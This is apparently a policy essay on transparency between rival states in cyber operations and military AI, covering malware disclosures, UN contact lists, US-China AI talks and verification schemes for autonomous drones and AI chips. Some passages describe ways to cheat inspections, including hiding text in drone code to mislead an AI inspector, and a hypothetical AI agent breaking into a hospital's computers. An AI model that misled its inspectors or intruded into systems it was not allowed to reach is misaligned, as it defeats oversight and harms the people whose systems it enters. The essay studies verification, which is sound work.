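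It is harder to tell how much of this pessimism came from the published words, because American forces were also acting on them. On the day of the November 2018 elections, Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, cut off internet access at a Russian troll farm that spread propaganda online. Axios' *Reading Cyber Command's message to Russia* (2019) called this a clear attempt to send a message. Russia was meanwhile planning a system that could isolate its internet from foreign attack, at an initial cost of about $380 million. A commentator for The Moscow Times (2019) described this as Russia's answer to American threats, but added that the system would also help the Kremlin block platforms that refuse to share information with Russian intelligence. The plan alone is therefore poor evidence of Russian fear.

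*Living in Digital Denial* reports that many Russian strategists consider cyber deterrence unworkable, but that Russian officials have publicly adopted something very close to it, largely in response to what they see as a Western build-up.

### Can a state reveal a cyber capability without losing it?

Sceptics think cyber weapons make poor signals, because the detail that would convince a rival would also help it repair the flaw the weapon exploits. Green and Long's conditions for revealing a clandestine capability support this view, since a rival can easily counter a cyber weapon if it can repair the flaw within hours. Many of the Russian critics also doubt that nuclear deterrence theory applies to cyberspace at all.

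Others think a state can reveal an effect while hiding the method. On 15 June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed "potentially crippling malware" in Russia's electric grid. The Internet Governance Project found this hard to reconcile with Cyber Command's stated goal of stability, unless the aim was deterrence. Russian engineers learn from such a report that there is something to look for, but they may have to search hundreds of power stations to find it. Their government cannot be sure the malware exists unless they find it, and even then it cannot tell whether the Americans were holding a threat in reserve or preparing an attack.

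A state can also give up one weapon to suggest that it has others. Suppose one country has secret access to 20 of its rival's networks and another has access to only one. If each shuts down one network for a day and the rival then fixes the flaw that let it in, the first country loses 5% of its access and the second loses all of it. The rival can reasonably infer that a country willing to do this has access to other networks. But the inference fails if the weaker country expected to lose its access the following week anyway. The stronger country may also lose more access than it planned, because if ten of its 20 entry points rely on the same flaw, a single repair closes all ten.

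These arguments are about threats. Revealing cyber capabilities is a particularly poor way to reassure a rival, because a government that proves it can break into networks by breaking into one still cannot prove that it has stayed out of all the others.

### Publishing the other side's malware

A state can expose a rival's cyber weapons without sacrificing its own. On 5 November 2018, the day before the American elections, a unit of Cyber Command posted a sample of Russian malware on VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where researchers study malicious files. U.S. Cyber Command's *New CNMF initiative shares malware samples with cybersecurity industry* (2018) presented the programme as a way to improve security worldwide. According to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away*, American teams had found the first samples on early "hunt forward" missions,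 in which they searched networks in Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia in partnership with those countries.

Cyber Command later exposed Iranian and North Korean malware too, sometimes with mocking cartoons. It released one North Korean sample on Valentine's Day with a picture of candy hearts. Internal documents obtained by Motherboard show that officials wanted to "impose cost" on hostile hackers by getting antivirus software to detect their malware quickly. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies, told Motherboard that the Pentagon was practically asking its adversaries to expose American tools in the same way.

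Antivirus companies use files from VirusTotal, so the releases probably helped defenders. There is no public sign that the releases made Russia more cautious or less suspicious. The only unredacted result in the documents was that the programme's Twitter account had gained 11,500 followers. In 2021 U.S. Cyber Command was still publishing new Russian malware. The hunt forward missions have themselves attracted suspicion. Persuasion's *Hacked in China* describes a Chinese critic, An Ping, who calls them a ruse for carrying out cyberattacks and stealing information.

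By 2024 the unit had posted no malware samples publicly for almost two years, though it still uploaded them without announcing it. It also shared more detailed information privately with over 60 partners, mostly companies. One former member regretted the loss of public accountability. The change suggests that the programme was most useful to people who could block the malware, and that they did not need a public announcement.

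### Contact lists at the OSCE and the United Nations

Governments have also tried to reduce suspicion by naming officials whom other states can contact about a cyber incident. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States, adopted 11 voluntary cyber transparency measures in 2013. They added five on cooperation in 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. One measure asks each state to name these contacts. At their fourth annual meeting, the OSCE counted 86 of them from 51 states.

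The United Nations took longer to set up its global contact directory. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the directory from a first mention in 2013 to its launch on 9 May 2024. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reports that 92 states had joined by then. A few weeks later, the UN tested the directory by emailing the contacts and asking for a reply within 24 hours.

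By July 2026, when the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security held its first full session, 125 states had joined the directory. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* gives some idea of how they use it. Russia complained of "dead contacts" and said that some capitals ignored its requests for political reasons. Germany said that "a certain state" kept sending it identical messages, even after German officials had answered and suggested another authority that could help.

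Germany did not name the sender, so it is unclear whether the two complaints describe the same exchange. Either way, some governments now argue about the directory itself. Russia presents it as an alternative to publicly blaming states for cyberattacks, and says the countries that ignore its requests are the ones making such accusations. Those countries may suspect that Russia wants to use the directory to keep its hacking out of the news. The Dominican Republic proposed publishing data on how contacts respond to requests, which would at least show whether they answer.

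The successes that delegates described mostly involved friendly states. Tonga said that existing relationships brought rapid help after an attack on its health system, and that it later named the culprit jointly with Australia and New Zealand. The record between rivals is worse. Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on cyber confidence-building measures in 2013, but these were frozen the following year, while the two countries were still exchanging missile launch notices in 2026. Ignoring a missile warning could start a nuclear war, which is not usually a risk when a state ignores an email about a hacked server.

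The UN's eight agreed measures cover contacts, national strategies, training and the protection of critical infrastructure. Dominioni records that a few states also proposed transparency about cyber capabilities, but no other states supported the idea. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia instead pressed for legally binding agreements. There is no good evidence that the contact lists have made rivals less suspicious of each other, though nobody seems to have measured this.

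### Disclosing doctrine and disclosing capability

Governments disclose cyber doctrine much more readily than capabilities, because a doctrine still works after a rival has read it. Lyu's reading shows that foreign analysts take doctrine seriously. But an accurate account of an aggressive policy will alarm them, and a promise of restraint will do little to reassure them unless they can check it.

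Lyu's own example of useful restraint is the 2015 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi on commercial cyber espionage. She cites reports that such spying attributed to China fell notably, at least in the first few months. Neither country had to show the other its tools, because companies could look for intruders in their own networks. Companies could not see every intrusion, and a short decline does not prove that China had changed its aims, but the decline is better evidence than briefings or lists of contacts have produced.

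The ministry with the interceptors could likewise rely on a rule that its neighbour can check, such as keeping them on its own side of the border. If it revises the rule, it should explain any deletions, since the neighbour will compare the two versions. Its secret orders should also match the published rule, because if contradictory orders leaked, the neighbour would have little reason to believe the next rule it published.

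## How rivals have read disclosures about military AI

In her articles on American cyber strategy, Lyu, a retired Chinese colonel, describes what she noticed in a foreign document and what she concluded from it. Such direct evidence is rare for military AI. Governments have published rules, signed declarations and opened talks, but many claims about how rivals interpreted these steps are guesses based on what the rivals did next.

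The best evidence of what a rival believes is what its officers write for each other. Public commentary is less reliable, and policy is the weakest evidence of the three. If China keeps buying autonomous drones after the United States promises restraint, it may disbelieve the promise, or it may believe the promise and want the drones for another reason.

### AlphaGo as an American capability

Some of the most direct evidence concerns research that nobody meant as a signal. AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world's best Go players, came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 Columbia University dissertation by W. Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, treating "private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

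Xiao's finding rests on what the researchers thought, so it is good evidence of how they interpreted AlphaGo, but not evidence that they became more afraid of the United States or that China's leaders agreed with them. Their interpretation was not foolish. Patell and Guest point out that a government can buy a company's technology without controlling the company, and the Pentagon has since made awards of up to $200 million to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

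American analysts see Chinese companies in much the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable AI systems and argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The party has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, so the American reading is probably the safer of the two.

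Several of these companies publish their models' weights, which is about as much technical disclosure as a developer can make. This has not reassured the American analysts. *Red Lines* includes the open weights and low prices in its description of the threat. Anyone can download the models and test what they do, but testing doesn't show how the party plans to use them, and publishing the weights lets more people misuse them.

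The ministry with the interceptors could face the same problem. If its supplier published a paper about a racing drone that beats human pilots, officers in a neighboring country might add that drone's abilities to their estimate of the ministry's forces. The ministry could say it has never used the software, but a hostile ministry would make the same claim.

### The Pentagon's directive and the Political Declaration

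The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves. The 2023 version exempts some supervised systems that defend a staffed site against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. The ministry's fixed interceptors might qualify for this exemption if they guarded a staffed base and an operator supervised them.

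A rival could find these rules somewhat reassuring because they describe who must approve a weapon and what the reviewers must check. It could also conclude that "appropriate" means whatever the Pentagon wants it to mean. The text supports both readings, and the rival cannot observe the reviews to learn which is more accurate.

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and to be able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

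The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that line before the first group of states endorsed the text in November 2023. Lyu had seen the removal of phrases from a cyber strategy as a bad sign, and a Chinese official could have read this deletion the same way. That reading would have been wrong, or at least premature, because President Biden agreed to very similar words with President Xi a year later.

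The reporter Jin Liang published an openly hostile reading of American promises in *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin argued that the United States poses as a "responsible user of AI" while it avoids real constraints and shifts the pressure onto its competitors. Jin also thought that Washington prefers rules made in a small circle of allies to rules made with China at the United Nations.

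Jin was explaining why the United States had refused to sign a different document in 2026, but the charge would also fit the Political Declaration. Chinese readers may see a text that the United States drafted and mostly friendly governments endorsed as the work of an exclusive club. The article shows that a party newspaper was willing to call American responsibility self-serving. It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese generals think, since the paper would have had reason to print it whatever they thought.

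### China's definition and its promises

In April 2018 China gave the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. To qualify, a system had to be lethal, run without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that went beyond what people expected. China said it would support a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them.

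Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China's definition does not cover an interceptor with an off switch or a tank-hunting drone that its crew can recall. American officials could therefore suspect China of offering to give up only weapons it had no use for. That suspicion is an inference from the wording. China may also have wanted to avoid outlawing ordinary air defences, a concern other governments share.

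China's 2021 position paper on military AI has been received more favourably. It warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and undermine "strategic mutual trust". War on the Rocks (2026), an American outlet on defence policy, cites this as a sign that both countries recognise the dangers, while noting that Beijing also thinks about AI in terms of the party's own security. The outlet thus treated the warning as partly sincere, probably because China would want to avoid an accidental war whatever its other aims.

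At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, the Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, also promised that China would keep weapons under human control, stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs. Li added that China would continue to make its armed forces more "intelligentized", China's term for the military use of AI. Policy transparency is a modest offer, since a government can explain its policy without disclosing what forces it has. Americans who have read the thousands of AI requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 may also wonder what China would count as an arms race.

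### Two refusals at A Coruña

The A Coruña summit was the third in a series on the responsible military use of AI. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, while China and the United States declined. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

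By late February, endorsements of the A Coruña text had risen to 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). More than 50 countries had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, including China and the United States. More than 60 had endorsed the second in 2024, including the United States but not China. None of the three documents was legally binding. Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised on the A Coruña text, said that some governments were uncomfortable with its more concrete policies.

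According to Jin, the United States refused because it wanted to protect its lead, keep its policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous and avoid having to be transparent, while China refused because it objected to vague principles that might lock in Western dominance. Jin conceded that China is catching up and wants room to develop its own systems, which is fairly close to the motive the article attributes to Washington.

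Jin also described both countries as being in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither could be sure that the other would keep the rules. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the same phrase at the summit. He said that because Russia and China were moving quickly, it was urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

If they meant "prisoner's dilemma" literally, openness would do less good than the stag hunt suggests. In the stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best, so it needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other does not. Suppose arming alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint arming 2 and lone restraint 1. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* gets 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from restraint. Arming is better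 by 1 whatever *p* is, so even perfect reassurance would not change the state's choice. Politicians use the term loosely, though, and Brekelmans may have meant only that restraint is risky when others are moving fast.

### What the UN votes reveal

The General Assembly votes on military AI every autumn, first in its disarmament committee and then in full session. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the 2025 results.

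| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents among China, Russia and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia and the United States |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia and the United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Russia and the United States |

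Russia has been the most consistent opponent of UN resolutions on military AI. The United Nations listed Belarus, India, Mali and Niger as opponents alongside it in 2023, and only Belarus and North Korea in 2024. China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, but did not oppose or abstain on the broader resolution on military AI. In 2026, 163 states backed another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

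The American position changed most. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later, under the Trump administration, it opposed a similar one on the grounds that it could lead to "a global governance regime", although the resolution mainly called for three days of discussion. Any rival that had taken the 2024 vote as a sign of lasting restraint had to reconsider within a year, which is an example of the type shift problem.

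The votes show what governments will publicly support, but they are poor evidence of what governments believe about each other. Russia may vote no because it thinks American promises are false, or because it wants no limits on its own drones, and the second reason would be enough. Talks in Geneva raise the same doubt. In September, Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November they agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding commitments. The United States and Russia hardly trust each other, yet they wanted the same outcome, so their opposition need not have come from distrust.

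### The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Little further cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The resolution on nuclear command systems gave both governments a chance to repeat the promise before other countries. It demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them, including those that use AI. The United States voted against it. China must have abstained, because it was not among the nine opponents and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

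The 2024 promise and the resolution differ a good deal, so the promise was not necessarily empty. A country that uses AI to sort radar signals but leaves the decision to launch with its president is keeping the 2024 promise. Other governments could still argue for years over whether its warning system has enough human oversight to satisfy the resolution. RSIS also observes that nuclear-armed states would not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

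The narrower promise that Biden and Xi agreed on, to keep a person in control, leaves out much of the danger, because a president who trusts a false warning from AI still counts as being in control. War on the Rocks points out that AI could report a threat that doesn't exist or push its users towards escalation even if a person makes the final choice.

Both governments still spoke of human control in 2026, so neither seems to regret the promise. This is evidence about policy, and it is equally compatible with each side believing the other and with each thinking it loses nothing by making the promise.

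### One agreement and two readouts

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had earlier described the idea as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-generated intelligence report had nearly "started a war" between the two countries that spring, during the American campaign against Iran.

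The two governments described the result differently. The American readout announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange is due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting said only that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and prevent its misuse, and added that AI must stay under human control.

The gap is narrower than these two documents suggest. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel in statements at the end of the visit. China's foreign ministry also announced plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, though its one-page statement gave few details.

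Differences in wording could still cause confusion about what the incident channel covers. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "superintelligence", but the Chinese readout kept to "AI". A channel for "superintelligence" might seem limited to the most advanced models, while one for "AI" might also cover a drone that drifts over a border because its vision software failed. InfoCom adds that the White House gave no starting date and that nobody had specified which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

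Experts who spoke to VOA were mostly thinking of civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers would be a likely reason to use the AI channel. Each government would first need to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using it. The planned military memorandum may therefore matter more for drones than the AI channel does.

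### What happened in November

On 10 November, before the next meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the two sides exchanged views on time. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself took place, because neither government appears to have announced a separate session or any exchange of testing methods.

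The main result was a spoken understanding about military AI, which the public knows mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that Bessent described it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person.

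The difference is large for a state with automatic interceptors, because shooting down one drone at night is a military decision but hardly a major operation. If the first wording is correct, every automatic launch breaks the agreement, but under the other two the state could leave its interceptors in automatic mode all year. A rival that remembered only the first wording might accuse an honest government of cheating.

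The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". That could refer to weapons, chatbots or both. China may have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred not to publish it, but an outsider cannot tell.

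In a less friendly move that week, the Commerce Department also further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent defended the limits in the same interview. In May the Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao had suggested that keeping disputes over chips out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere. Bessent insisted that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. Chinese officials may have found that hard to accept, although this is a guess, and they did not leave the talks.

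### Building confidence or gathering intelligence

War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and the channel are best seen as confidence-building measures. They do not limit anyone's forces or provide a means of verification, but they could reduce the risk of accidental war. They might also give early warning, because a rival's behaviour is easier to notice when it departs from shared expectations. Chris McGuire, who used to work on the US National Security Council, likewise told a panel that talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

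Other supporters value the talks for what they could reveal about China, a reason that Chinese officials will find less comforting. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a discussion in San Francisco in July at which Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, defended the talks as a way to get "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

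Chu left that post in 2010 and does not speak for the present government. She was also talking to Americans, some of whom doubt that talks with China are worth having and are more likely to be persuaded by an argument from self-interest than by one about trust. But Chinese officials can also read her remarks in the newspaper. Many of them already believed that strong states use transparency against weak ones, as Segal found after the 2014 cyber briefing, and her remarks would seem to confirm that belief.

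Both descriptions of the talks can be true. If a Chinese official explains how the army tests a targeting system, the Americans may worry less about an accident but also learn which conditions the testers neglected. Triolo expects the incident channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information, which suggests he takes this risk seriously.

The claim that the talks build confidence is still a prediction. Nobody seems to have compared what Chinese or American officials believed before September 2026 with what they believe now. China agreed to the channel two months after Chu spoke, which suggests that her argument did not deter it, but China may have expected to learn as much about American weaknesses as it revealed about its own.

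The first serious incident should provide better evidence. Suppose an American AI agent gets into a Chinese hospital's computers, and the United States reports it before China notices. Chinese officials would then have seen the United States admit something embarrassing that it could have kept quiet. If China found the intrusion first and got no reply when it contacted the United States, those officials would have some reason to trust American disclosures less.

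## Ways to disclose enough without disclosing too much

A state can show that it is trustworthy before any accident happens, by designing a disclosure that lets its rival check one claim and learn little else. The least demanding designs are confidence-building measures, which three studies have considered for military AI. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that the information-sharing arrangements of the Cold War could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre listed specific measures and the drawbacks of each. Puscas's study maps the risks that such measures should address, but leaves the measures to a later stage of the UN project.

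### Publishing how a state tests, but not what it found

A ministry can publish the stages that an AI weapon must pass, the officials who approve each stage, and the changes that require a new review, while keeping the results secret. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to carry out strict reviews but not sharing its own. CNAS suggests doing the same for AI testing.

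Publishing a testing procedure proves very little, because a ministry can skip even an excellent procedure whenever the army is in a hurry. It also reveals little if the ministry leaves out the test conditions. CNAS worries more about the measure succeeding, since a rival that learns to test its weapons properly will have weapons that work better. A state therefore has to decide whether it is more afraid of a rival's drones working well or behaving erratically.

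The most useful part of a published procedure may be the list of changes that require a new test. Marijan argues that militaries should re-evaluate a system after every update, and notes that a reconnaissance system that worked well in Ukraine might be unpredictable in a desert. If a procedure ignored updates, a rival would conclude that the original test means little.

### Notifying exercises and incidents

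CNAS also proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side would announce when its autonomous systems will operate in a disputed area, both would follow rules for encounters, and their officers would have a hotline for questions. An older precedent is maritime prize law, which governed whom warships could attack while out of reach of their governments. A rival could tell whether a drone obeyed such rules without seeing its code.

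A notice reveals a time and a place, which the sender can keep fairly vague. A dishonest state could hide a raid among notified flights or report a deliberate intrusion as a malfunction, but a long record of notices makes either deception harder. In a hypothetical case where a ministry makes 1,000 flights a year and one in 500 accidentally strays over the border, its neighbour should expect about two strays a year, with only about a 2% chance of six or more. Six reported malfunctions in a year would therefore deserve an explanation.

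Militaries could also mark their drones with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. This would help a pilot who meets one over disputed water, but a hostile state could easily use false markings.

The record of such agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. In the First World War, submarine crews ignored the rules on attacking ships because surfacing to obey them was too dangerous. Some in China are interested in such agreements, however. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

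The idea of an incidents agreement has developed slowly. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether one was feasible. One workshop participant believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) still presents the agreement as a possibility and calls confidence-building measures "not a panacea".

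These proposals reveal little that would help an attacker, so they deal with exploitation better than with disbelief. A rival can believe the disclosures when both sides want to avoid an accidental war, the shared interest Horowitz relies on. But they give the rival much less reason to believe that a state has no plans for a deliberate war. Marijan reports that Horowitz and colleagues expect exchanges of technical information to make even adversaries more willing to talk. Governments using the UN's cyber contact directory now quarrel about unanswered messages, which suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. According to Marijan, Puscas would start with the most dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons. That seems sensible, because both sides have the strongest reasons to keep their word there.

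A state that wants to be believed about anything else has to let its rival check its claims. But Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and considers this a political choice that leaves the agreements fragile.

### What an observed test proves

Suppose two neighbouring states each have 400 armed drones of the same class, and each wants to show the other that none of its drones can fire without a person's approval. They agree to hold a demonstration.

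On the morning of the test, the visitors choose five of the host's drones, and each drone makes ten runs at targets the visitors have placed. The visitors decide which 25 of the 50 runs the operator will approve. In some of the other 25, they cut the radio link to see what the drone does without its operator. The drones fire on all 25 approved runs and on none of the rest.

The visitors have learned something about faults but almost nothing about deliberate cheating. If the drones fired without approval one time in ten, there was a 93% chance that at least one of the 25 unapproved runs would have shown it. If they did so one time in a hundred, the chance was only 22%. As for cheating, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that "lethal autonomy" may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. If so, a dishonest host would turn the setting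 off for the day.

The host can limit what the test reveals. Because the claim is about approval, not recognition, the targets can be plain white panels. Visitors will not learn whether the drones can tell a real truck from an inflatable one, but they will still see how far the drones fly and how the drones behave when they lose their signal.

That evening the host could send all 400 drones a new program that lets them fire by themselves. The test would still be accurate, but only for a program that was no longer on any drone. Because of this problem, Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

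### Tying the fielded drones to the tested ones

The two states therefore need a way to show that the drones in service run the program the visitors saw. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests opening only a small part of each drone to inspectors. Engineers would divide its software and hardware into closed "quarantine zones", where inspectors assume there is AI, and open "verification zones". The part that releases the weapon would be in a verification zone. A short program called a checkpoint would screen what enters that zone. It could accept target coordinates from the closed navigation software but would reject any order to fire that didn't come from the human operator.

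Inspectors would read the checkpoint and trace where its orders come from. If the host has built the drone as described, they can conclude, without seeing the vision program, that no AI in the closed part can fire the weapon. They would see the code that releases the weapon, which might help a hacker. The bigger obstacle is that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, so armies would probably have to introduce the design gradually with new drones.

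Before leaving, the inspectors would calculate a cryptographic hash of the open code. A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function produces from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different string. Reconstructing the file from the string is impractical, so the inspectors could keep the hash without keeping the code. On a later visit they would calculate the hash again, and if it differed, the code had been changed.

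The states should probably hash only the open part. If they hashed everything, every improvement to the vision program would change the hash and set off an alarm. If the checkpoint is separate from the vision program, the army can update the program every week without changing the hash.

A dishonest host has several possible replies:

- It could restore the approved code the night before a visit. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, or a device on each drone could regularly calculate the hash and broadcast it, though Mittelsteadt describes this device as theoretical.
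- It could store the approved code for the device to find and run something else, so the inspectors would need proof of what the drone is actually running.
- It could wire a second trigger around the checkpoint, which only a physical examination would reveal.
- It could leave the drones alone and program the operator's console to approve every attack. The console would then have to be open to inspection as well.

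Inspectors could also look for AI chips. Kallenborn thinks the lack of one would be strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously, but Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. Armies now use many small drones, so inspectors should not treat a missing chip as proof.

In a similar method, nuclear inspectors compare a warhead with a "golden copy", an object they have already authenticated, using an instrument that limits what they learn about the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports the first complete instrument of this type with no digital logic or programmable parts. If the instrument contained a computer, both sides would have to check it for anything hidden. Drone inspectors cannot avoid this problem, since the drone they are inspecting is itself a computer.

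An AI inspector might eventually read a drone's whole program and report only whether it complies with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away. Both states would need to trust the inspector, and the state being inspected might hide text in the drone's code to mislead the inspector.

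All these designs need what Daley calls "filterability". The answer about compliance must be separable from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a rival state.

### Checking after an attack

Altmann instead proposes checking human control afterwards, an idea he first published in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). For every attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone would separately record when it fired. Both records would stay with the army, but an international organisation would collect their hashes. Months later it could ask for the records of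 particular attacks and check that they matched.

A match proves nobody has changed the record since the attack. The drone would also store the console's hash, which proves the two were in contact at the time. By the time anyone compares the hashes, the records should be of little use to an enemy. A cheat could try to fake the operator's video before calculating the hash, or not record an attack at all. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. He suggests looking for drones that react too quickly for a person to be controlling them, or swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators.

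Of all the designs, this one handles software updates best, because it checks each attack rather than the program. But it would do little to reassure a neighbour that fears a surprise attack by 400 drones, because the neighbour would get the records long after the attack. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining the records with routine inspections and national intelligence, and they expect the risk of exposure to outweigh the uncertain military benefits of cheating. Their argument is more convincing for small violations than for cheating by a state that expects to win a war in a week.

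### Checks on computing use

Other proposals involve checking the chips that train and run AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives examples from across the range.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and cloud companies' records | That a large cluster is busy, and roughly how busy | Usable now |
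| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there on the day | Usable now |
| Timing signals between a chip and known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a model came from the declared training run | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | That all parties agreed to a run before it began | Speculative |

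The checks a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that timeline, a project begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034.

To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record the data used. Inspectors would repeat parts of the training and check whether they got the same result. They could do this on computers that both sides trust, so that they couldn't take the model with them. A developer could still cheat by training a forbidden model on undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only one analysis supports the claim that outsiders can detect a hidden site with the power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It adds that active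 concealment needs more study.

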